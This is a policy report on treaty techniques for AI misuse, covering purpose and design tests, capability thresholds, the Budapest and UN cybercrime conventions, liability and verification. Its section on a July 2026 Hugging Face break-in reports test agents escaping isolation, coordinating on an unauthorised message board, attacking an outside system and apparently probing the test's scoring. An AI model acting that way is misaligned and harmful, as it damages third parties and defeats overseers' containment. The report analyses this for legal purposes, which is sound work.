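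A purpose test forbids an item or activity unless it serves a permitted purpose. Arms control lawyers call it the general purpose criterion. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, as UNODA quotes it, bans biological agents and toxins if their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic purposes are those that prevent disease, such as making vaccines. The article uses this test instead of naming specific germs.

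Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention works the same way. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must also fit those purposes. Chlorine shows why the drafters chose this method. Water companies buy it in bulk to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A list of banned chemicals would have to include chlorine or leave it out. Under the purpose test, a water company can keep its chlorine cylinders, but an identical cylinder becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier intends to gas people with it.

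National laws apply the test to individuals. Kiribati's chemical weapons statute, in the PacLII collection of Pacific law, begins its list of permitted purposes with industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical purposes.

The test does not go out of date, because it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But purpose is hard to observe. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine does some of the same work as one that grows it for a bomb. Mistakes about purpose can be serious. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, relying partly on satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis cites the attack as an error about biological weapons, although American officials said at the time that the plant was linked to an ingredient of a nerve agent.

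Quantity helps inspectors to infer purpose. A few grams of a toxin are consistent with research, but several tonnes are not. AI has no good equivalent, since a hospital and a poisoner would each need only one copy of a model. The type of model may be better evidence. Inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation from anyone who had retrained a model on data about dangerous pathogens and removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests, though a biodefence laboratory might have a good one.

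A purpose test would not prohibit a general-purpose model that its developer sells for ordinary work, even if the developer is careless. It would apply to a person who uses that model for a hostile purpose, if the drafters listed AI models among the objects the treaty covers.

### Tools designed mainly for crime

Another technique is to define the act by what a tool was designed to do. The second part of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in the text reprinted by the National Academies, covers weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". A missile warhead built to spray bacteria has no innocent explanation, so its design is sufficient evidence of hostile purpose.

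The cybercrime treaties apply a similar test to hacking tools. Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention and Article 11 of the UN convention, both called "Misuse of devices", cover a device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or a computer system. The UN text follows the Budapest wording closely but adds "obtaining" to the forbidden conduct.

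The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters debated at length whether to cover only devices made exclusively or specifically for crime. They decided this was too narrow, because prosecutors would rarely be able to prove that a device was made only for that purpose. They also rejected covering every device and letting guilt depend entirely on the owner's intent. They settled on an objective test of the device's main purpose, and expected that this alone would usually exclude dual-use tools.

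Besides showing what the tool was designed for, prosecutors must prove that the accused intended someone to use it to commit one of the offences. In both treaties, the clause excludes authorised testing and the protection of a computer system, so a bank can hire a firm to try to break into its network. States may opt out of all of the clause except the ban on selling or distributing passwords and similar access data for criminal use.

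This test would almost certainly not cover a general-purpose model, because its developer did not design it primarily for crime and does not intend anyone to commit a crime with it. The test may cover an open-weight model that someone has retrained on malicious software and advertised to criminals, because that person has adapted it for crime. The passwords clause has no design test, so it would probably apply to someone who sells stolen logins for an AI service to let buyers in without permission, even if the service is respectable.

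### Lists and the Wassenaar "intrusion software" control

A list of controlled items gives more certainty. A customs officer can compare a shipment with the list without asking about anyone's motives. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three such lists, called schedules, which name individual chemicals or describe families of them. Schedule 1 includes sarin, mustard gas and ricin.

The schedules identify the chemicals that are subject to verification. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An unlisted poison is still a chemical weapon if someone intends to kill with it, although a state doesn't have to declare it under the rules for listed chemicals.

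A list of forbidden AI systems could include a general-purpose model by name, but that would also prohibit students and accountants from using it. The list would soon be out of date, because developers replace their models often and anyone with enough skill can alter an open-weight model and publish it under a new name. It would therefore have to describe a class of software, which governments have found difficult before.

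The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods subject to export controls. It isn't a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

The members defined intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the way a program runs so that it would follow outside instructions. The members controlled the systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

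Security researchers do much of this work for defensive reasons. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw, to show the manufacturer that the flaw is real. Many exploits fit the definition of intrusion software, so the know-how for writing them could count as controlled technology. A researcher in Berlin who privately explained an exploit to a manufacturer in California might have needed an export licence. An international company could also have needed one for its own offices to share information during an attack.

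Objections intensified in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the controls. The department received more than 200 comments, and security companies were among the critics. That same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a Tokyo contest that paid researchers for demonstrating flaws in phones, because taking the results out of Japan was legally complicated. The US government abandoned the proposed rule and asked the other members to renegotiate the controls.

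The members agreed on the main changes in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it) and for "cyber incident response". They also replaced broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control", and excluded software that only installs authorised updates. The American rules based on this text took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

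The amendment kept the technical definition and added exceptions based on why people share the information. The members needed these exceptions because attackers and defenders write much the same code.

The intrusion-software control would probably not cover a general-purpose model today, because the model is not "specially designed" to generate or control intrusion software. It would be even less likely to cover an open-weight model, because Wassenaar's dual-use lists generally exclude software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. This exception protects ordinary open-source software and published research, but it could also let a developer avoid needing a licence for a dangerous model by releasing it publicly without restriction.

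### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold forbids or regulates anything that can do more than a stated amount. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate ground-launched missiles with a "range capability" of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Neither government could keep such a missile by promising to use it only in defence.

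This technique is the most likely of the four to cover a general-purpose model. If a treaty regulated every model that enables an untrained person to make a biological weapon, it would apply even to a model intended for homework. The main objection to this breadth is that the threshold would also apply to the developer's innocent customers, who may be nearly all of them. It therefore suits a duty to take precautions better than an outright ban.

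Numerical limits can lead to disputes over whether a country has crossed them. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in 2019. An AI model's ability would be harder to measure than a missile's range, because the result depends on how evaluators test the model and what other software they connect to it. Lewis's warning about China's proposals in conventional arms talks also applies here, since a government can always propose a limit just above the measured ability of its own best model.

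Uplift is also a difficult threshold because the ordinary tools it is measured against keep improving. Suppose a model gives substantial uplift when a company finishes training it, and a year later somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model. The first model has not changed, but it now adds very little to what anyone can download. The company could then argue that a competitor's reckless release had made its own model lawful. Drafters can avoid this by comparing the model with the tools available on a fixed date, or with specific tools such as textbooks and search engines, although either comparison will look artificial after a few years.

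The limits on training computation discussed earlier are easier to apply, because a developer can count the operations, but they are only a rough substitute for a limit on dangerous ability. A small model trained on biological data may fall below the limit and still be more useful to a weapon-maker than a large one trained mostly on novels and news.

### Two clauses and five cases

The two clauses below are this report's own illustrations, and no government has proposed them. They use the techniques in a simple form.

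> **Biological uplift.** Each state party shall make it an offence for any person to use an AI model, or to give others access to one, if the model provides substantial uplift in making a biological weapon, except for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes.

> **Cyber-attack.** Each state party shall make it an offence for any person to make, possess or supply an AI system designed or adapted primarily to enter or disrupt computer systems without right.

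The biological clause combines a purpose test with a capability threshold, and the cyber clause uses a design test. In cybercrime treaties, "without right" means without permission or other legal authority.

| Case | Biological clause | Cyber clause |
|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Misses it in practice | Misses it in practice |
| Company selling access to a general-purpose model | Misses it, even if the company is careless | Misses it |
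| Publisher of open weights | Unclear | Misses the publisher, but catches someone who adapts the model for crime |
| Security researcher | Correctly leaves them alone, if they can show their purpose | May wrongly catch them |
| Criminal user | Catches them only if the uplift was substantial | Misses them if they use an ordinary chatbot |

Suppose government scientists use an AI model to design a pathogen for a secret arsenal. They are persons, so the biological clause applies to them on paper. But the government that ordered the work would have to prosecute its own staff, and it could describe the programme as "protective". The cyber clause has a wider gap. According to the Council of Europe's report, "without right" excludes what officials do under lawful government authority, including for national security. A military unit that builds an AI system to shut down a foreign power grid may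 therefore be acting with right under its own country's law. To cover either group, a treaty needs a separate promise by the state about its own conduct.

A firm sells access to a general-purpose model without any added safeguards, although its own tests have shown that the model could help someone make a weapon. The biological clause does not cover the firm because its purpose, making money from ordinary customers, is peaceful. The cyber clause does not cover it either, because the firm did not design the model primarily for attacks. The clauses should cover this firm while still exempting careful ones.

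The biological clause does not specify whose purpose counts when someone publishes a model's weights. If the publisher's purpose counts, a university that releases a model for research commits no offence, however dangerous the model is. If the user's purpose counts, the university commits an offence as soon as one of a million users is a terrorist. Neither reading is sensible. The cyber clause holds a person who downloads the model and turns it into an attack tool liable, but not the publisher. This divides blame reasonably but does nothing to stop the download.

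*The security researcher.* One researcher tests whether a model's safeguards prevent it from explaining how to grow a pathogen. The biological clause does not cover her because her purpose is protective, though good records would help her show this. Another researcher builds an AI system that finds flaws in software and proves them by breaking in. He uses it only on his own machines, but it would work equally well on anyone else's. A prosecutor could argue that he designed it for unauthorised entry, and the illustrative cyber clause makes mere possession an offence. The real cybercrime treaties protect him by requiring criminal intent and exempting authorised testing. The illustrative clause does neither, which is roughly the mistake the Wassenaar members made in 2013.

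Both clauses can fail to cover a criminal user. If a man asks a chatbot how to make a toxin because he wants to poison his neighbours, the prosecutor must prove under the biological clause that the chatbot gave him substantial uplift. If the chatbot was old and its instructions were wrong, he has a defence, even though he intended murder. The cyber clause does not cover a woman who uses an ordinary chatbot to plan a break-in to a bank's computers, because the chatbot is not a hacking tool. She commits the separate crime of illegal access when she gets in, and perhaps a punishable attempt before then.

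Some of these faults are easy to repair. The criminal user's offence should depend on intent alone, regardless of the quality of the model's advice. To protect researchers, the cyber clause should copy the treaties' intent requirement and their exception for authorised testing. That change would make it harder to convict a seller who carefully avoids asking what customers want.

The company and the publisher need a different kind of rule, because their fault is failing to prevent harm. A treaty could require states to make developers test any model that might exceed a stated capability threshold and withhold its dangerous abilities from customers they have not checked. A company can do this by screening accounts and monitoring requests, but a publisher of open weights cannot supervise copies on other people's computers. For open-weight models, the duty would amount to a ban on publication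 above the threshold.

People who value open models would see that ban as the clause's worst error, while people who fear misuse would see it as the main reason to have the clause. Better drafting can't settle that disagreement, but it can make clear what the ban rules out. Drafters can do this by writing "publish" where they mean it and by stating the threshold precisely enough for a developer to know whether a model crosses it.

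### How a treaty keeps up with technology

Treaties are slow to amend, so drafters often put technical details in an annex that is easier to change. An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs a special conference and then ratification by governments. Under Article XV, a technical change to the chemical schedules needs neither. If the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is considered approved. It takes effect for all parties 180 days after the director-general notifies them of the approval. If a party objects, the full conference of states parties decides.

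States used this procedure to add Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces the negotiations. Kelle worked at the OPCW during most of them. These were the main steps:

- On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England.
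- On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1.
- On 14 January 2019, the Executive Council recommended the proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.
- On 9 April 2019, Russia objected within the 90 days, which sent the proposal to the conference.
- On 27 November 2019, the conference adopted the proposal together with a shortened Russian one.
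- On 7 June 2020, the new schedule took effect.

The listing took 27 months from the attack and almost 20 from the formal proposal. The first seven months passed partly because no one had made a formal proposal. Guatemala raised the possibility of an amendment in early April 2018, and Russia soon suggested that the organisation's staff draft it. Kelle observes that those calling for action did not fully appreciate that a state party had to submit a request. Without an objection, the change would probably have taken effect around October 2019, so the dispute added about eight months.

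Russia's part is encouraging for other treaties, because it joined the final consensus even though Britain held it responsible for the attack, which Russia denied. Russia had first proposed listing five groups of chemicals. The Council rejected this package, largely because the organisation's staff had found that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and Russia later withdrew that group. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position after the other states accepted its alternative proposal to list further chemicals.

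The two sides also drafted their entries differently. The American, Canadian and Dutch text described broad families that include about 300 billion possible molecules by the estimate Kelle gives, not counting certain ring-shaped variants. The corresponding Russian entries covered seven. A broad description makes it harder for a chemist to escape the list by changing a few atoms, but it may also include substances that are not very toxic. Drafters of an AI annex would have the same choice between naming a few models and describing a class.

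In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedule took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on it, even though the schedule covered 300 billion molecules. The OPCW's laboratories found that the agent combined features of two of the new entries but belonged to neither. Kelle concludes that no list, however long, will ever be complete, and recommends that states reaffirm and clarify the purpose test.

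The purpose test already covered both poisonings, because anyone who uses a toxic chemical to murder people is using a chemical weapon. The new entries helped with checking, because states had to declare relevant facilities that worked with the listed chemicals, and the organisation added data on some of these chemicals to the database that laboratories use to identify samples.

A treaty on AI misuse could have a similar structure. Its main text would forbid the act through a purpose test, and an annex would set the capability thresholds and approved tests that trigger a developer's duties. If the annex fell behind the technology, helping someone build a weapon would still be illegal. The annex should probably not define crimes by individuals. In many countries only parliament can create an offence, and a person shouldn't go to prison because an international committee changed a threshold.

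AI developers can release several generations of models in 27 months, so an AI annex would need a faster procedure. The parties could shorten the waiting periods, perhaps to 30 days for objections and 60 for changes to take effect, or let a large majority override an objection quickly. Shorter periods would give companies less time to adjust, and governments might refuse to join if others could outvote them on rules for their most valuable firms. The annex would also need some secrecy, because a published list of the exact tasks that make a model dangerous would help someone who wanted to misuse one.

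States can sometimes keep a treaty current without changing it. The Budapest Convention uses deliberately neutral language, and defines a computer system as any device that processes data automatically by following a program. Smartphones and tablets hardly existed when states concluded it in 2001. According to a Council of Europe guidance note, the committee of parties agreed in 2006 that the definition covered newer kinds of device, so no parliament had to ratify a change.

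This works only if the existing wording covers the new technology. The same committee could reasonably agree that the word "program" includes an AI agent built to break into computers, but it could hardly agree that a general-purpose chatbot is "designed or adapted primarily" for crime, because the drafters chose those words to exclude general-purpose tools.

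## Treaties that make individuals liable

A precise definition does little good if a suspect can escape trial by crossing a border. States write suppression conventions to prevent this.

### How a suppression convention works

The 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking is the usual model.

1. The treaty defines the offence. A person on board an aircraft in flight commits it by taking control through force or threats.
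2. Each state party makes the act a crime in its own law, with severe penalties.
3. Each party gives its courts jurisdiction, the authority to try the case. The country where the aircraft is registered must do this, and so must the country where it lands with the suspect on board.
4. A party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or give the case to its own prosecutors.
5. The parties help each other with evidence, such as witness statements.

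The fourth step is the most important. If a man hijacks a Swedish aircraft over Italy and later turns up in Peru, Peru must extradite him or submit the case for prosecution, "without exception whatsoever", even though it has no connection with the crime. The treaty does not promise a trial or a conviction, so Peru's prosecutors may decide that the evidence is too weak.

The fifth step could matter just as much for AI misuse, because the server holding a suspect's chat records may be in another country.

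### Nineteen instruments against terrorism

Since 1963, states have concluded 19 international instruments against terrorism, counting protocols and amendments. They cover acts such as sabotaging aircraft, attacking ships, bombing public places and financing terrorism. By the end of the 1970s, the treaties on hijacking, aircraft sabotage, attacks on diplomats and hostage-taking required states to extradite or prosecute suspects (Harvard Sussex Program, *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*, 1998).

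India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, but states have still not agreed on one. They disagree about whether it should exempt people who fight foreign occupation and whether it should cover the acts of armed forces. The separate treaties avoid most of this argument because governments could agree to ban specific acts, such as hijacking an airliner, without agreeing on who is a terrorist.

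The Hague convention took effect only ten months after its adoption, during a wave of hijackings. The 1999 convention on terrorist financing had just four ratifications before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Later that month, the Security Council ordered all states to criminalise terrorist financing, which helped the convention spread. It took effect the following April, and almost every state has since joined. Narrow treaties can spread fast, but in both cases governments were reacting to attacks that had already happened.

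It is harder to tell whether the treaties reduced crime. Hijackings in the United States fell sharply after 1972, but American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973. A month later, the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute or return them. Screening probably reduced hijackings more than the Hague convention did.

The treaties also work badly when a government is behind the crime. In 1991 the United States and Britain accused two Libyans of the Lockerbie bombing, which had killed 270 people. Libya replied that the 1971 convention on aircraft sabotage allowed it to try the men itself. The two governments did not trust a Libyan court to judge an attack they blamed on Libyan intelligence. It took UN sanctions and a special Scottish court in the Netherlands to bring the men to trial in 2000.

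Treaties that criminalize specific acts also leave some dangerous acts uncovered. The 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention covers devices that release biological agents in public places, and later treaties cover carrying biological weapons by ship or aircraft, but none of them clearly covers someone who is still growing the pathogen at home.

### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group at the two universities, began drafting a treaty to fill that gap in 1996. The treaty would make it a crime under international law for anyone to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, retain, transfer or use biological or chemical weapons. It would also criminalize threatening to use them, ordering these acts, or knowingly giving substantial assistance.

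The preamble of the *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing* biological or chemical weapons justifies holding individuals liable by stating that such weapons result from the decisions of individual people. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004) adds that all states have a right and a responsibility to combat crimes this dangerous.

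The Biological Weapons Convention already requires states to ban developing and producing biological weapons on their own territory. But if someone makes such a weapon and flees abroad, the country where he hides may have no jurisdiction over the crime. The Harvard Sussex draft would oblige that country to extradite or prosecute him. It would also apply to government scientists and soldiers, while the bombing convention exempts much of what armed forces do.

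The assistance clause could cover someone who uses an AI model to help a weapon-maker and knows what the help is for. It would probably not cover a company that knows only that some of its millions of customers may be dangerous.

States have never opened negotiations on the draft, so there is no official record of their objections. One likely reason is that the draft would let foreign courts try their officials. A government with a biodefence laboratory might fear that a rival would arrest its scientists at an airport, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could clear them. Participants in the drafting discussions suggested making the draft a protocol to an existing weapons treaty, which might have reassured some governments. By 2004, states also had a quicker way to deal with private weapon-makers.

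### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to several countries. Its rules concern non-state actors, meaning people or groups who are not acting under a state's lawful authority. Every state must:

- refrain from supporting non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
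- pass and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance others who do;
- secure related materials and control their export.

Because Resolution 1540 bound every UN member without ratification, India and others objected that a council of 15 states should not legislate for the world. The resolution omits most of the enforcement mechanisms of a suppression convention. It contains no duty to extradite or prosecute and sets no minimum penalty. A committee collects reports on what states have done, but it cannot punish a state whose laws are inadequate.

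States could apply the resolution to AI without changing its text. Its definition of related materials includes technology on national control lists, if someone could use it to make these weapons. A government that put certain biological AI models on its list would therefore have to control them. The Council could also adopt a new resolution on AI, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto it.

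### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is a suppression convention for computer crime. Parties must criminalise a set of computer offences, give their police powers to preserve and seize data, and keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2026, with another 13 states invited to join.

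The convention has two protocols. The first covers racist and xenophobic material, which was kept separate so that countries with strong protections for speech, such as the United States, could accept the main treaty without it. The second, open for signature since 2022, would speed up access to electronic evidence. It needs five ratifications to take effect. According to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026), Costa Rica's ratification in the spring of 2026 was the fourth.

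### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia wanted a global alternative to the Budapest Convention and started the UN negotiations. The treaty that came out of them is much closer to Budapest than Russia had intended. Its Articles 7 to 17 cover:

- illegal access, interception, and interference with data or systems;
- misuse of devices, such as hacking tools;
- computer-related forgery, theft and fraud;
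- child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent;
- laundering the proceeds of crime.

These offences apply whether or not the offender uses AI, but states may exclude some AI-generated images. Article 14 covers visual material that "depicts, describes or represents any person under 18" in real or simulated sexual activity, which can include a wholly artificial image. A state may limit the offence to material showing an existing person, which would exclude an image of an invented child but not an altered photograph of a real one. The Budapest Convention covers "realistic images" of minors, but parties can opt out of that part.

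Adults have less protection. Article 16 defines an intimate image as a visual recording of something that was private "at the time of the recording". A faked nude picture records no private event, so the article probably does not cover it, although a state may cover such pictures in its own law.

#### Extradition and evidence

The duty to extradite or prosecute is weaker than in the Hague convention. A state has to prosecute only if it refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its national and the requesting state asks it to prosecute. If a Brazilian hacker attacks a French hospital and moves to Vietnam, Vietnam may refuse extradition on other grounds without having to try him.

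The rules on evidence are much broader. Police must be able to order the preservation of data for up to 90 days at a time, obtain stored data and, for serious offences, intercept communications. States must help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if it is not a computer crime. If someone used a chatbot to plan a biological attack, investigators could use these rules to request the chat logs.

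#### Signatures and ratifications

Seventy-two countries signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025. Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, called this support unexpectedly high. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, including Britain, Canada and Australia but not the United States. Only three states had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. A senior Russian lawmaker told TASS in April that he expected Russia to ratify it by the end of the year.

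The three ratifying states, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have already limited their commitments, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Qatar rejected Articles 14, 15 and 16, so it has accepted no duty under this treaty to criminalise child abuse material. Azerbaijan will treat illegal access as a crime only if the intruder gets past security measures with a dishonest or criminal aim. All three opted out of the clause that would let other parties take them to the International Court of Justice. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* had suggested that this clause might bring Russia before the court.

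#### The human rights dispute

Critics mainly fear the evidence rules. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports widespread concern that autocratic governments will use the treaty to obtain data for political repression. For example, if a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, such an insult is a serious crime under the treaty's definition, so the country's police could ask another country for a blogger's messages.

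The treaty does let the other country refuse a request if the act is not a crime under its own law, if sending personal data would break its privacy rules, or if it has good reason to believe the request is political. Article 24 also requires safeguards such as independent review, "as appropriate" and under national law. Iran tried to delete several protections in August 2024, and the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records the votes.

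| Proposed deletion | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2): the treaty does not permit suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Article 24: safeguards on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22): right to refuse political requests for evidence | 25 | 109 | 17 |
| Article 14(3): option to narrow the offence on abuse material | 51 | 94 | 10 |

Supporters point to these results and to the practical value of the rest of the treaty. *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*, an opinion column in the Honduran newspaper La Prensa, argues that suspects can delete evidence with a click while ordinary requests between governments take too long. The treaty also offers training and technical help to poorer countries. Costa Rica's delegate, quoted by Digital Watch, called the text "not perfect but possible".

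Supporters are right that the treaty rarely forces a careful government to assist in repression. But the safeguards depend on the country that receives the request. An official there who sympathises with the requesting government, or has too many files to read closely, can approve it. Two repressive governments could already help each other without this treaty, so it adds danger mostly in countries with weak courts or overworked officials.

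#### The proposed protocol on further crimes

The General Assembly also ordered talks on a protocol with additional offences. The first formal session is due from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to a document list that includes the Council of the EU's *Presidency note for the possible Protocol to the UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The convention must have at least 60 parties before they can consider adopting a protocol, so no new offence is close to adoption.

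*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals from China and Russia. China wants to criminalise the intentional use of AI to spread false information. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, offences involving "historical content" and any other intentional unlawful act online that causes substantial harm. Such wording could make political speech a crime, and a state could then use the treaty's evidence rules to pursue it.

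Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States considers the talks premature. Britain would require proof that neither the convention nor any other international framework covers the problem. That is a sensible test for AI. Offences for people who deliberately use AI to commit computer crimes would mostly fail it, but a provision on break-ins that no person intended would be more likely to pass.

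### The Hugging Face attack and the problem of intent

The Hugging Face break-in happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyber-attacks. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

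The agents entered a computer system without permission, which both cybercrime conventions forbid. Prosecutors would have had an easy case if 700 people had done this, but both conventions also require a person to have acted intentionally.

Criminal courts try people and organisations, not software, so the agents cannot be guilty. OpenAI's engineers intended the agents to attack, but only inside the test, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they wanted an attack on Hugging Face. The Council of Europe's explanatory report leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and some countries define it broadly. In Germany, for example, a person can act intentionally by recognising that a harmful result may well happen and accepting it. A prosecutor there would look for evidence such as a warning that the agents could escape, read by a manager who then accepted the risk.

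OpenAI itself would be difficult to convict for a related reason. Article 18 of the UN convention makes companies liable for "participation in the offences", so there must first be an offence. The Budapest Convention also covers companies whose poor supervision made a crime possible. Even then, a natural person under the company's authority must have committed the crime for its benefit, and an AI agent is not a natural person.

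On the published facts, probably nobody committed an offence as either convention defines it. The UN convention would not have applied anyway, because it is not in force and the United States has not signed it. The United States is, however, a party to the Budapest Convention. National laws can be stricter than either treaty.

More ordinary cases will raise the same question. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out a competitor's wholesale prices. The agent finds a leaked password, logs in to the competitor's system and returns the prices. The shopkeeper may never have thought about how the agent would get them. He is guilty if he knew or accepted that it would break in, but his request may not show whether he did, because an honest shopkeeper could have typed the same words as one who carefully avoided asking.

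*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) refers to "adversarial" rather than "malicious" use of AI, partly because intent is hard to determine. This wording helps in a policy report, but a criminal court would still have to decide what the defendant meant to do.

### Negligence, company liability and due diligence

States could drop the intent requirement in some cases. A treaty could make it an offence to run an AI agent without reasonable precautions if the agent then breaks into someone else's system. The prosecutor would have to show what precautions a careful operator would have taken, such as testing the agent without internet access, but would not have to prove what the defendant intended.

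Many governments dislike treaties that would send people to prison for negligence. The Council of Europe's 1998 convention on environmental crime would have required states to criminalise negligent pollution, although they could limit this to gross negligence. Only Estonia ratified it, and it never took effect.

A negligence offence could also make AI less safe. Companies test models for dangerous abilities to find them before customers do, and engineers who risk prison may test less or keep quiet about accidents. Drafters could reduce this problem by protecting operators who report an incident promptly, unless the operators were grossly reckless. Drafters would also need to define reasonable precautions, perhaps in a technical annex, because developers do not yet have a settled standard for containing agents.

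Making the company pay avoids much of this difficulty. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled oil off Cornwall in 1967, states adopted a convention that makes shipowners liable for oil pollution without proof of fault, up to a limit. Owners of larger tankers must carry insurance. An equivalent rule for AI would make whoever runs an agent pay for the damage it does. Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI was careless, and insurers would have a reason to inspect a company's precautions before covering it.

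Compensation suits a cyber-attack whose damage can be paid for, but it is much less useful for a released pathogen, which could cause more harm than any company or insurer could pay for. A limit on liability would also let the richest developers treat accidents as a business cost, unless regulators could impose fines as well. The UN convention already allows civil or administrative penalties for companies, so states would not have to create a new type of penalty.

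China's proposal for the protocol includes a standard of liability between intent and strict liability. As Anjum and Abdalla describe it, firms that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using them. A similar test might cover an AI company that ignored repeated signs of misuse on a customer's account. But without a clear list of those signs, the test could also make a small hosting firm liable for not knowing what its customers intended, or encourage firms to monitor everyone.

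The third possibility is to hold the state responsible. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Under the wider duty, which lawyers call due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent people from using its territory to harm other states if it knows or should know of the danger.

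After July 2026, a government with a leading AI company on its territory cannot easily claim it did not know that agents under test might attack outsiders. But states disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations, and the relevant norm UN members endorsed in 2015 is voluntary. A treaty could settle this by listing each state's duties, such as setting containment rules for tests, requiring companies to report escapes and having the power to stop a test. A state that failed to pass or enforce those rules would then be in breach, whatever the engineers intended.

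For now, unintended harm is mainly a problem for a cyber treaty, because making a biological weapon still normally requires a person to handle the material, and a court can examine that person's purpose. This difference would shrink if AI agents could order DNA and direct automated laboratories without anyone checking the work.

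## What makes a limit possible to verify

A government can promise to prosecute weapon-makers or supervise AI tests and then do neither, so other states need a way to find out. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state party keeps its obligations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes its aim as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations.

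### From declaration to judgement

Verification can be a chain of six steps, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for all of them.

1. Each state declares its relevant sites and what they produce.
2. Other states and the treaty's inspectorate observe what they can from outside, for example through trade statistics or satellite images.
3. They compare the declaration with these observations. If one country reports selling 50 tonnes of a chemical and the buyer's government reports importing five, somebody has made a mistake or is hiding something.
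4. They ask the state to clarify the difference. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has ten days to answer another state's formal request.
5. Inspectors visit the site, where they check records and may take samples.
6. The states parties judge whether the evidence shows a violation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared activities follow the rules and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Finding undeclared activities is usually harder, because inspectors have no list to work from.

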